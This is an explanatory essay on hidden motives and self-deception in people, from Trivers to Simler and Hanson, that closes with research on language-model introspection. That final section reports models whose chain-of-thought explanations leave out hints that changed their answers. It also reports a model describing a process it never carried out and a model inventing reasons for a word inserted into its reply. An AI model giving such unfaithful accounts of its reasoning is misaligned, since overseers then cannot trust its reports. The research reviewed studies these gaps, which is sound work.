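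Healthy people can make themselves forget things. In 2001 Michael Anderson and Collin Green had people learn pairs of words, then repeatedly showed them the first word of some pairs and told them not to think of the second. They later remembered those second words less well. Anderson and Green saw this as a possible mechanism for repression. Kihlstrom objected that they had not shown that the forgotten words still influenced people or that people could recover them. A hidden motive has to keep affecting what a person does, and these words may have been lost.

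### How ignorance could pay

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers explained self-deception differently. People can often gain by persuading others of falsehoods, for instance that they are braver or more generous than they are. Their listeners gain by catching them, and liars tend to give themselves away, for instance by seeming nervous. But a person who believes what she is saying isn't lying, so she shows no signs of lying. Natural selection could therefore favour people who believe convenient falsehoods, including falsehoods about their own motives.

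Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add two advantages of self-deception. Lying is mentally tiring because the liar has to keep track of both the truth and the lie, and someone who believes her own story avoids that effort. Others may also punish her less if they find out that the story is false.

A forum post, *Trivers on Self-Deception*, applies this to motives. A man who gives to charity may believe that he is doing the right thing when he is really trying to impress people. In the comments, an online game player describes how he and his team found a flaw in the game that made it easy to win. When the administrators accused them of cheating, he was furious, because he believed the team couldn't have known it was a flaw. Later he reread the team's private messages and found that he had told everyone not to mention it to the administrators,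 in case they objected.

His anger would have been less convincing if he had remembered this, as Trivers would predict. But he may just have enjoyed winning too much to ask why the administrators might object. In that case he would not have hidden anything from himself, and Mele's theory would account for his behaviour.

### Contestants and debaters

Researchers can test Trivers's hypothesis by giving some people a reason to persuade others and seeing whether the persuaders' private beliefs change. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele did this with 288 participants in Munich, in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). Everyone took a 15-question intelligence test and privately estimated the probability that they were among the top two in a randomly chosen group of four. An honest estimate gave them the best chance of winning money. Before estimating, half of them learned that they could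 later earn €15 by convincing "employers", face to face, that they had done well on the test.

| | Average estimate, no persuasion expected | Average estimate, persuasion expected |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (288 people) | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Second experiment (400 people) | 54.4% | 60.8% |

Since half of the people in each group of four are in the top two, accurate estimates would average 50 per cent. In both experiments, people who expected to persuade someone were more overconfident. The first result stops being statistically significant if one removes a single participant who gave an estimate of 5 per cent, but the second is firmer. People who did not expect to persuade anyone were overconfident too, so at most part of the overconfidence came from the chance to persuade.

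The researchers also tested whether confidence helped contestants persuade employers. Before the meetings, each contestant saw a coloured ball drawn by a computer. The colour correctly indicated whether they were in the top two 75 per cent of the time, so some contestants became more or less confident by chance. Each contestant then told each employer, in a single sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. For every percentage point that the ball added to a contestant's private confidence, employers' estimates rose by about 0.32 points. The effect was only slightly smaller when the researchers controlled for the number the contestant had stated, so the contestants' manner apparently mattered as well.

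If Trivers is right, real confidence should matter most when listeners are good at spotting lies. In a third of the sessions, the employers had a three-minute lesson in lie detection. Confidence did not reliably help in these sessions, but the coloured balls happened to be right for nearly everyone, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of confidence from that of ability.

Other experiments have similar results. In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) gave people a persuasive task and measured how they processed information. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* reports that the participants, who were paid to present a man called Mark as good or bad, took in information about him selectively, convinced themselves, and then convinced others. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to persuade others overestimated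 how well they had done on a test, looked for flattering feedback, and became more persuasive as their confidence grew.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 people at four international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters were about 7 percentage points more inclined than their opponents to believe factual claims that favoured their own side. After an hour of hearing both sides, the gap was still about 5 points. Raising the reward for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The effects were about a fifth of the average size in laboratory studies. Before the debate, the two sides did not differ reliably in how they divided money between charities.

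This happened partly because debaters put more work into finding arguments for their own side and did not allow for this when judging the facts. Their case is much like that of the son remembering his father's kindness. The debaters had a good reason to concentrate on one side, and their beliefs followed without any plan to deceive anyone.

### Did they hide anything?

These are good experiments, but the motive was not hidden. The contestants knew that they wanted to convince the employers, and the debaters knew which side they had to argue. They may not have known that their motive had changed their beliefs. That would be a lack of impact awareness, which is much more ordinary than pursuing an aim one doesn't know about.

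It is also uncertain whether people who convince themselves keep the truth somewhere in their minds. *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* reports that people who made claims after uncertain feedback about their performance still sweated somewhat as liars do. They may have deceived themselves while their bodies still registered the truth, or they may equally have known they were exaggerating. If self-deceivers do give such signs, Trivers's argument is weaker, because he held that believing one's own claims would remove them.

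A simpler explanation than Trivers's is that people like to think well of themselves. *The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* describes decades of evidence that people ignore or explain away bad news about themselves to keep a positive self-image. This could explain why the people in Munich who didn't expect to have to persuade anyone were overconfident. It doesn't explain why those who did expect to were more overconfident, unless the prospect of boasting to a stranger makes people want to feel cleverer.

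Even if Trivers is right about why self-deception evolved, it does not follow that anyone has a hidden motive to deceive. A liking for sugar helped our ancestors survive, but a child who takes a biscuit doesn't have a hidden motive to survive a famine.

### Schools, hospitals and charities

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson make the much broader claim that people are often wrong about why they take part in common practices and institutions. They apply this claim to ten areas of life, including medicine, education, politics and charity. Students, for example, say that they go to university to learn, but Simler and Hanson think they go largely to show employers how able and hard-working they are. They think people hide such motives from themselves for roughly the reason Trivers gives, which is that it is easier to seem admirable if you believe you are.

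Almost nine years later, Hanson says the book has sold more than 60,000 copies but has had little of the effect he hoped for. Reviewers treated it as psychology and said that psychologists already knew its main point. Most specialists in the areas it discusses didn't review it, and few people, including the two authors, went on to look for hidden motives elsewhere.

Hanson thinks his theory may also explain why specialists ignored the book. If intellectuals have hidden motives, they will avoid subjects where they can't find respectable motives that fit what they do, and hidden motives may be such a subject. This is too much like von Osten's explanation of his horse's mistakes. If specialists had taken up the book with enthusiasm, Hanson would surely not have counted that against it. They may have ignored it because it was outside their field or didn't convince them.

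He also predicts, more usefully, that if people's real motives differ from their stated ones, reforms that serve only the stated motives will attract little support. For example, a course that taught twice as much but gave no qualification should have trouble finding students, while one that taught nothing new but carried more prestige should not. But this result wouldn't show that the motive was hidden, since many students say openly that they are there for the degree.

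### Aim or side effect?

A student who works in the library every evening may meet his future wife there, but this doesn't show that he went to find one. To show that people have a hidden motive for a practice, Simler and Hanson need more than the fact that it brings a benefit people don't mention, since that benefit may be a side effect.

An observer can begin by removing the benefit, as in the experiment in which people avoided a stranger in a leg brace only when the choice of film gave them an excuse. If the student keeps going to the library after the women have left, he probably wasn't going for them. If he stops, their presence made a difference, but perhaps only because it had made the library pleasant and he had got into the habit of going.

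An observer can distinguish an aim from a habit by watching what a person does when the old behaviour stops working and a different one would work. Suppose the women move to a café across the road. A man with a habit will keep going to the library for a while. If he instead suddenly prefers working in cafés, and then takes a liking to rowing when the women join the rowing club, it is hard to believe that meeting them is a side effect.

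This still wouldn't show that he hides the aim from himself. He may know it and be too embarrassed to say so, or he may never have thought about it. To show that he has a motive for not knowing, an observer would have to change that motive. If he acknowledged the aim after learning that nobody would think less of him for it, embarrassment might have been keeping him from seeing it, or he might just have become more willing to admit it. I can't think of an experiment that would cleanly separate these explanations, and none of the studies above does.

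### Feelings that a person cannot place

Billon's own solution to Sartre's problem is that people feel their repressed motives but can't properly identify them or use them in reasoning. He relies on Ned Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with pain. It is access-conscious if the person can use its content in reasoning and deciding what to do.

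The two usually go together, but Billon thinks they don't have to. Someone about to go on a long journey may feel vaguely uneasy. She would notice if the feeling suddenly stopped, but until then she may not be able to say that it is anxiety, let alone that the journey is causing it. On one well-known theory, people who have panic attacks make a more serious error of this kind by mistaking the bodily effects of anxiety for a heart attack.

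Mary, then, feels an intense fear of dying. The fear drives her to reject the diagnosis, avoid her doctor, and mistake the fear itself for general unease or a physical symptom. She is conscious enough of the fear to push it away, which answers Sartre, but not in a way that would let her think about it. Billon compares her to an addict who gives in to a craving against his better judgement. The addict acts intentionally but on impulse, and Billon thinks repression is intentional in the same way.

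This fits Mary better than it fits the man with the brother. A burst of fear can make someone put down the telephone, but building a career takes years of planning. Perhaps he feels a small pang whenever his brother succeeds, and each pang influences one decision, such as which job to apply for. That would explain the pattern without a hidden plan, but outdoing his brother would then be less like an aim and more like the result of many separate impulses.

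Billon accepts that the evidence is incomplete. Researchers have found people who seem to have feelings they can't identify, but this doesn't show that anyone fails to identify a feeling *because* she has a motive not to.

### Would she recognise it as her reason?

Someone who believes in hidden motives could say that an unacknowledged motive can make an act intentional if the agent would recognise it as her reason were she honest and self-aware. On this view, what she knows about her aims matters less than what she would say about them under those conditions.

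The idea has something in common with a remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein that Billon quotes. Wittgenstein said that people discover causes by experiment, but that finding someone's reason essentially involves her agreeing to it. He allowed that she might not have been conscious of the reason when she acted, but he did not conclude that it was an unconscious cause. He thought it was a confusion to treat a reason as a cause seen from the inside.

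The proposal does separate motives from other hidden causes. Someone who snapped at a colleague because she was hungry may accept that hunger was the cause, but she won't say that she snapped *in order to* do anything about it. The man with the brother, however, might say, "Yes, that is what I was after", and understand why he turned down a better job in a field his brother had never heard of.

This proposal is a reasonable account of what it would *mean* for a hidden motive to be someone's reason, but it is not much use as a test of whether it was. People can agree to a reason that was never theirs because it sounds plausible or because an analyst keeps suggesting it. They can also reject a true one out of pride. Requiring the agent to be "self-aware" rules out these mistakes only if "self-aware" means that she would identify her motive correctly, and then we have to know her motive before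 we can tell whether she is self-aware. An observer therefore needs other evidence of the motive.

### A gift to a hospice

Suppose Clara donates every year at a dinner for a children's hospice, where the host reads out the donors' names. She says she gives to help the children, and she means it. Her friends think she is generous, and they would think so even if she were giving to impress them.

| Possible explanation | What Clara could find out | What an observer could find out |
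|---|---|---|
| She wants to help, and admiration is a side effect | That she doesn't mind if the host leaves her out | She gives about as much anonymously |
| Her wish for admiration biases what she attends to (Mele) | That she has never asked how the hospice spends its money | She gives more when named, and would rather know who is coming than what the money does |
| She believes in her own generosity because this helps her to persuade others (Trivers) | Very little, since a convenient belief feels like any other | Whether her sincerity impresses people, but not easily whether she believes it for that reason |
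| She represses a wish for admiration (Freud) | Perhaps only that the subject annoys her | She gives more when named, and avoids discussing why |
| She feels the wish but takes it for something else (Billon) | A glow when the host reads her name, and a pang when her neighbour gives more | She gives more when named, and perhaps reacts visibly to the neighbour's gift |

Now suppose the hospice also sends her many appeals by post, and tosses a coin each time to decide whether to publish the donors' names. It tells her the result before she gives. She gives £60 on average when it will publish her name and £25 when it won't. An observer who sees these figures knows that publicity raises her average gift by about £35. She also gives when nobody will hear about it, which suggests that admiration isn't her only motive.

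The £35 difference could still have a respectable explanation, because Clara may want to encourage other people to give. The hospice could check this by publishing some donor lists only after the appeal has closed. If she still gives £55 to those appeals, setting an example to other donors can't explain much of the difference. And if she gives less whenever someone else has just praised her in public, it begins to look as though she wants admiration, whether it comes from donating or from something else.

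Clara could run much the same experiment on herself by keeping a record. Unlike the observer, she can also focus on the glow she feels when the host reads her name and ask what it is about. If she says, "I was hoping my neighbour would hear", she may have recognised her reason. But if she says only that the figures must be right, she knows her motive the way the observer does, by inferring it from her behaviour.

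Clara might also refuse to look at the figures. People sometimes have good reasons for avoiding information, so her refusal wouldn't prove that she is hiding something. Kam draws on a distinction between wilful ignorance, in which a person avoids anything that might inform her, and rational avoidance, in which she knows what she is avoiding and why. If Clara says she would rather not find out how vain she is, because she might stop giving and the children would be worse off, she has already guessed what the figures show.

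## Can a language model report the causes of its own outputs?

The hospice could change whether it published Clara's name, but it could not directly strengthen her wish for admiration. Researchers can make a similar change to a language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. They can record every number the model computes while producing an answer, change some of them and run it again. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that experimenters can't set a particular internal state in a person and then ask about it, so they have to influence that state through what the person sees and hears.

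Several groups have therefore asked of language models what Nisbett and Wilson asked of people, which is whether an explanation of an answer depends on what produced the answer or is only plausible. Researchers can check this when they have introduced the cause themselves.

However, researchers can record a model's internal states without understanding them. A model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every word into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Nobody knows what most of the patterns in these lists do, so a recording can contain the cause of an output without researchers knowing it is there.

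The three senses of "unconscious" change slightly when the agent is a model. A disposition is unintended if the developers did not mean to train it. A cause is unnoticed if it affects the model's answer but is missing from its report, and unobservable if inspection has not found it. Saying that a model "notices" a state here means only that its reports depend on that state. None of these experiments tests whether models have experiences.

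### Hints that explanations leave out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons for the choice. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that followed this or a similar bias, and only one mentioned the bias. They could also ask the same model the same question with and without the bias, which nobody could do with the shoppers in the stocking study.

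Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave two of these models questions with a hint added, for example that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The researchers adjusted for answers that would have changed anyway because models choose words partly at random. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief. Both models date from early 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

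A model that doesn't mention a hint may still have had information about the hint's effect. Its training may have rewarded explanations that look like good reasoning, and "a professor told me" doesn't look like good reasoning. In that case, the model would be more like a student who thinks a word pair is too silly to mention than one who never noticed its influence.

Models also describe processes that did not happen. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. They think Gemini was imitating the many human writers in its training data who have described how they work.

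### Preferences the model was never told

To rule out imitation, researchers need a cause that no human account would suggest. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose on behalf of fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, chooses between washing machines that differ in five features, such as noise and price. The researchers gave each character random weights for the features and trained the model on the resulting choices, without ever stating the weights. Each feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the value of a machine is the sum of

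weight × feature

over all five features. Suppose Samsa's weights are −0.8 for noise and −0.3 for price, and the other features are equal. A quiet, expensive machine with 0.2 for noise and 0.9 for price scores −0.16 − 0.27 = −0.43. A noisy, cheap one with 0.7 and 0.1 scores −0.56 − 0.03 = −0.59, so he buys the quiet one.

In a new conversation, where the model could not look back at its choices, the researchers then asked it to state the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense about washing machines would not help. The researchers compared the model's answers with the weights implied by its choices.

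Early in training, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) chose much as the characters would, with a correlation of 0.82 between intended and actual weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but not to report accurately. Before the training, most of the models reported their choices better than chance, probably because common sense guided both the choices and the reports, as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted.

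How accurately a model reports its preferences seems to depend on which layers training puts them in. A model with 14 billion parameters reported them much more accurately when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suspect that preferences in later layers come too late for the parts of the model that put things into words.

They also estimated how much each trained part of a model contributed to its choices and to its reports. In 32 pairs of models, the two sets of contributions were more alike in the accurate reporter (an average similarity of 0.34) than in the inaccurate one (0.08). This is better evidence than accuracy alone that the reports draw on the preferences themselves, and the researchers obtained it without using what the reports said.

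The researchers chose these preferences, but they could compare choices with reports in the same way for a disposition that nobody meant to train. Other dispositions seem to work similarly. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked (summarised in Lindsey, 2026, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*).

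A model could correctly report a preference because it has stored a fact about itself, without detecting the preference as it affects the output. To test whether a model can detect its current state, researchers have to change that state and ask the model about it.

### Adding a concept to the activations

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, did this with the company's own models. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, he recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Next he told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On the injection trials, he added the pattern at one layer while the model processed the question and wrote its reply:

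new activations = old activations + strength × pattern

The model received the same text either way, so the text held no clue.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model replied coherently, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the injected concept, and named that concept correctly. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. Anthropic's publicly released models never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting concepts also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

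After a weak injection, the model usually failed to report anything. After a very strong one, it might talk about the concept without reporting an injection, or produce nonsense. In one trial with "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another, it denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then correctly reported that something was odd, which it could have inferred from its own words, as any reader could.

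Lindsey calls a report introspective only if it meets four criteria. It must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning it would have been different if the state had been. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) repeats a warning that a model can describe a state accurately without its description depending on that state. The state's influence on the report must also be internal, which rules out the amphitheatre reply. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, and not merely put the state into words. If injecting "love" makes a model finish the sentence "I am thinking about" with the word "love", the result meets the first three criteria but not the fourth. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that any model meets the fourth. He argues that a pattern for bread does not by itself push a model towards answering "yes", so a correct "yes" needs some further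 step.

He also tested whether a model can tell if it meant to say a word. He asked Opus 4.1 for the word that came to mind as it read a sentence, replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually replied that the word was an accident. If he injected the activation pattern for "bread" while it read the original sentence, it more often claimed the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no such effect, so the model seems to have been drawing on its earlier activations. The participants in the card trick also defended choices they had not made, but nobody had altered their thoughts while they were choosing.

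### Detecting a thought and guessing "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two large models whose activations anyone can inspect. Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of usable trials at its best layer, and Llama in 32 per cent at its best. Neither named the right concept in more than 14 per cent of trials at any layer. Neither reported an injection when there was none.

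When the models named the wrong concept, they tended to name common, pleasant, concrete things, whatever concept had been injected. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the content, their mistakes would probably have resembled the injected concept, as "cake" resembles "bread".

The timing of the guesses supports the same conclusion. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, while right ones often came later. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often but, for injections at later layers, mentioned the concept much less. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. The continuing injection sometimes pushes the guess towards the right word. They compare this with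 Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

Other evidence suggests that a model's answers can carry some information about the content of an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected one of nine concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a smaller Qwen model. With a helpful prompt, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which concept it was, out of a maximum of about 3.17 (log₂ 9) if all nine were equally likely. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make a concept's name more probable without the model recognising it as the injected thought. This seems right, and it makes naming the concept weaker evidence of introspection than detecting the injection.

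Even tests of detection need careful controls. At one setting, the injection led Qwen to say in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect a thought in itself more often than it gave either of these answers. But with injections at many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, which suggests that the question and the injection together made it tend to say yes.

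### What sets off the alarm?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that a model can detect an injection only through its own internal states, but they question what it detects. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two, they added trials without an injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it.

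Two of the models Singh and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, had reproduced Lindsey's pattern on ordinary trials but often classified the obsession prompts as injections too. When they offered "manipulation of the text" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. They could not test the Claude models Lindsey used, because researchers outside Anthropic can't alter those models' activations.

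This is good evidence that these models were not recognising injections as injections, but weaker evidence against introspection. A man can tell that his heart is racing without knowing whether the cause is coffee or bad news. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. They also object that a very simple mechanism could produce the same reports. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, and nobody would say that the program was representing its own states. They think researchers can settle this only by looking at how the model produces its reports.

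In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues injected a concept at one of ten marked words in a text, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first word of the answer, so the model could not infer anything from what it had already written. On average, three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of injection trials, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the positions. Random patterns of the same size did not produce this result, so the models were not just responding to the size of the disturbance. However, the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in earlier trials. One model also often named a position when nothing had been injected, and with one set of labels it correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of such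 trials.

The researchers traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in the text to another. "Gate" heads affect whether the model reports a position, and "router" heads help select which one. When the researchers copied gate activity from a trial with one injected position and router activity from a trial with another, the model usually reported the position from the router trial. When they reset the gates to normal, the model tended to stop reporting positions, regardless of router activity.

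Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspection, rather than an alternative to it, if the report depends on the internal change, does not come from reading the output, and is not a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues also require a state that represents another state, and by that standard two groups of heads passing signals along could still be an elaborate version of the threshold program. The disagreement is now mostly about what should be called introspection.

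### Could anyone else have known?

Comșa and Shanahan use a much looser definition, in which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. Their example is a model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. Gemini's temperature was set low, and it correctly estimated this from its recent answers, which had been consistent and unadventurous.

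Siyuan Song and colleagues object that anyone could have read the same answers and drawn the same conclusion. They require privileged access, meaning that the model's way of learning about its state must be more reliable than any method that takes as little computation and is available to an outsider without special knowledge. They applied a similar test to a finding by Felix Binder and colleagues that a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour does. As Lindsey reports, Song and colleagues found that models also predict similar models better, and a model is most similar to itself. Similarly, a woman may predict her twin's choices well without access to her twin's mind.

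Song's requirement seems the better one for this purpose, since Gemini's estimate is a clear case of self-inference. Lindsey's experiment meets it if the outsider can only read the text, but researchers can also read the activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's processing of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which one. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to answer the same question. Ferrara made a similar comparison using changes that a model either had or had not undergone.

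| What the answer had to identify | Probe | Model's own answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence, early in training (Rubin and colleagues) | 98.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Which sentence, released model (Rubin and colleagues) | 99.1% | 89.6% | 11.1% |
| Whether anything had changed, two models (Ferrara) | 95.8% and 75.0% | No better than chance | 50% |

So the model has an advantage over someone who reads its words but not over someone with a probe, though the probe learned from several hundred labelled examples, which might count as special knowledge. Rubin and colleagues could locate the altered sentence in 37 per cent of trials even in an untrained network. Detecting a disturbance this easy to trace is a poor test of whether a model could report the ordinary causes of its answers, which may be much harder to find.

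### When the answer leaves it out

Ferrara tested eight models with at most 15 billion parameters and found that none could report whether he had altered its activations. Given a random altered trial and a random unaltered one, the models' reports would pick out the altered one with probability 0.5007, which is about chance. Zou and colleagues got better results with models of similar size, perhaps partly because they searched for the concepts, layers and strengths that worked best.

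Ferrara's models did contain information about whether he had altered their activations. After he trained one to report these changes, it was right on all 200 test trials. Another always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower when he had altered its activations. Similarly, Logan and Crump's typists slowed down after mistakes they didn't report.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes the same gap for a pattern of activations it calls a pain state, a label that leaves open whether the model feels anything. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, a probe could detect it where the answer was forming, and the model could be trained to name it without error. But without that training, asking the model about the pattern produced almost no more reports of it than the control conditions did.

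Some models may fail to report their states because training taught them to deny having any. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removed the pattern that leads the model Gemma to refuse requests. Gemma's detection of injections then rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent by showing the model a document arguing that introspection is possible in AI. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points, so the document did more than encourage the model to say yes.

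Training can also make reports more accurate. Before Gemma had any training as an assistant, it reported an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not researchers had injected one. Macar and colleagues found that another model first detected injected thoughts accurately after its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. These pairs were not about injected thoughts, so the developers do not seem to have intended to train this ability.

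Researchers can train a probe to find an injected concept because they know which trials contain it. They don't have similar labels for what causes a model to recommend one job applicant over another. They can record all the activations behind the recommendation, but if the applicant's surname made the difference, they have to think of surnames before they can look for their effect. They can then change the surname and run the model again to see whether it mattered, whatever reason the model gave.
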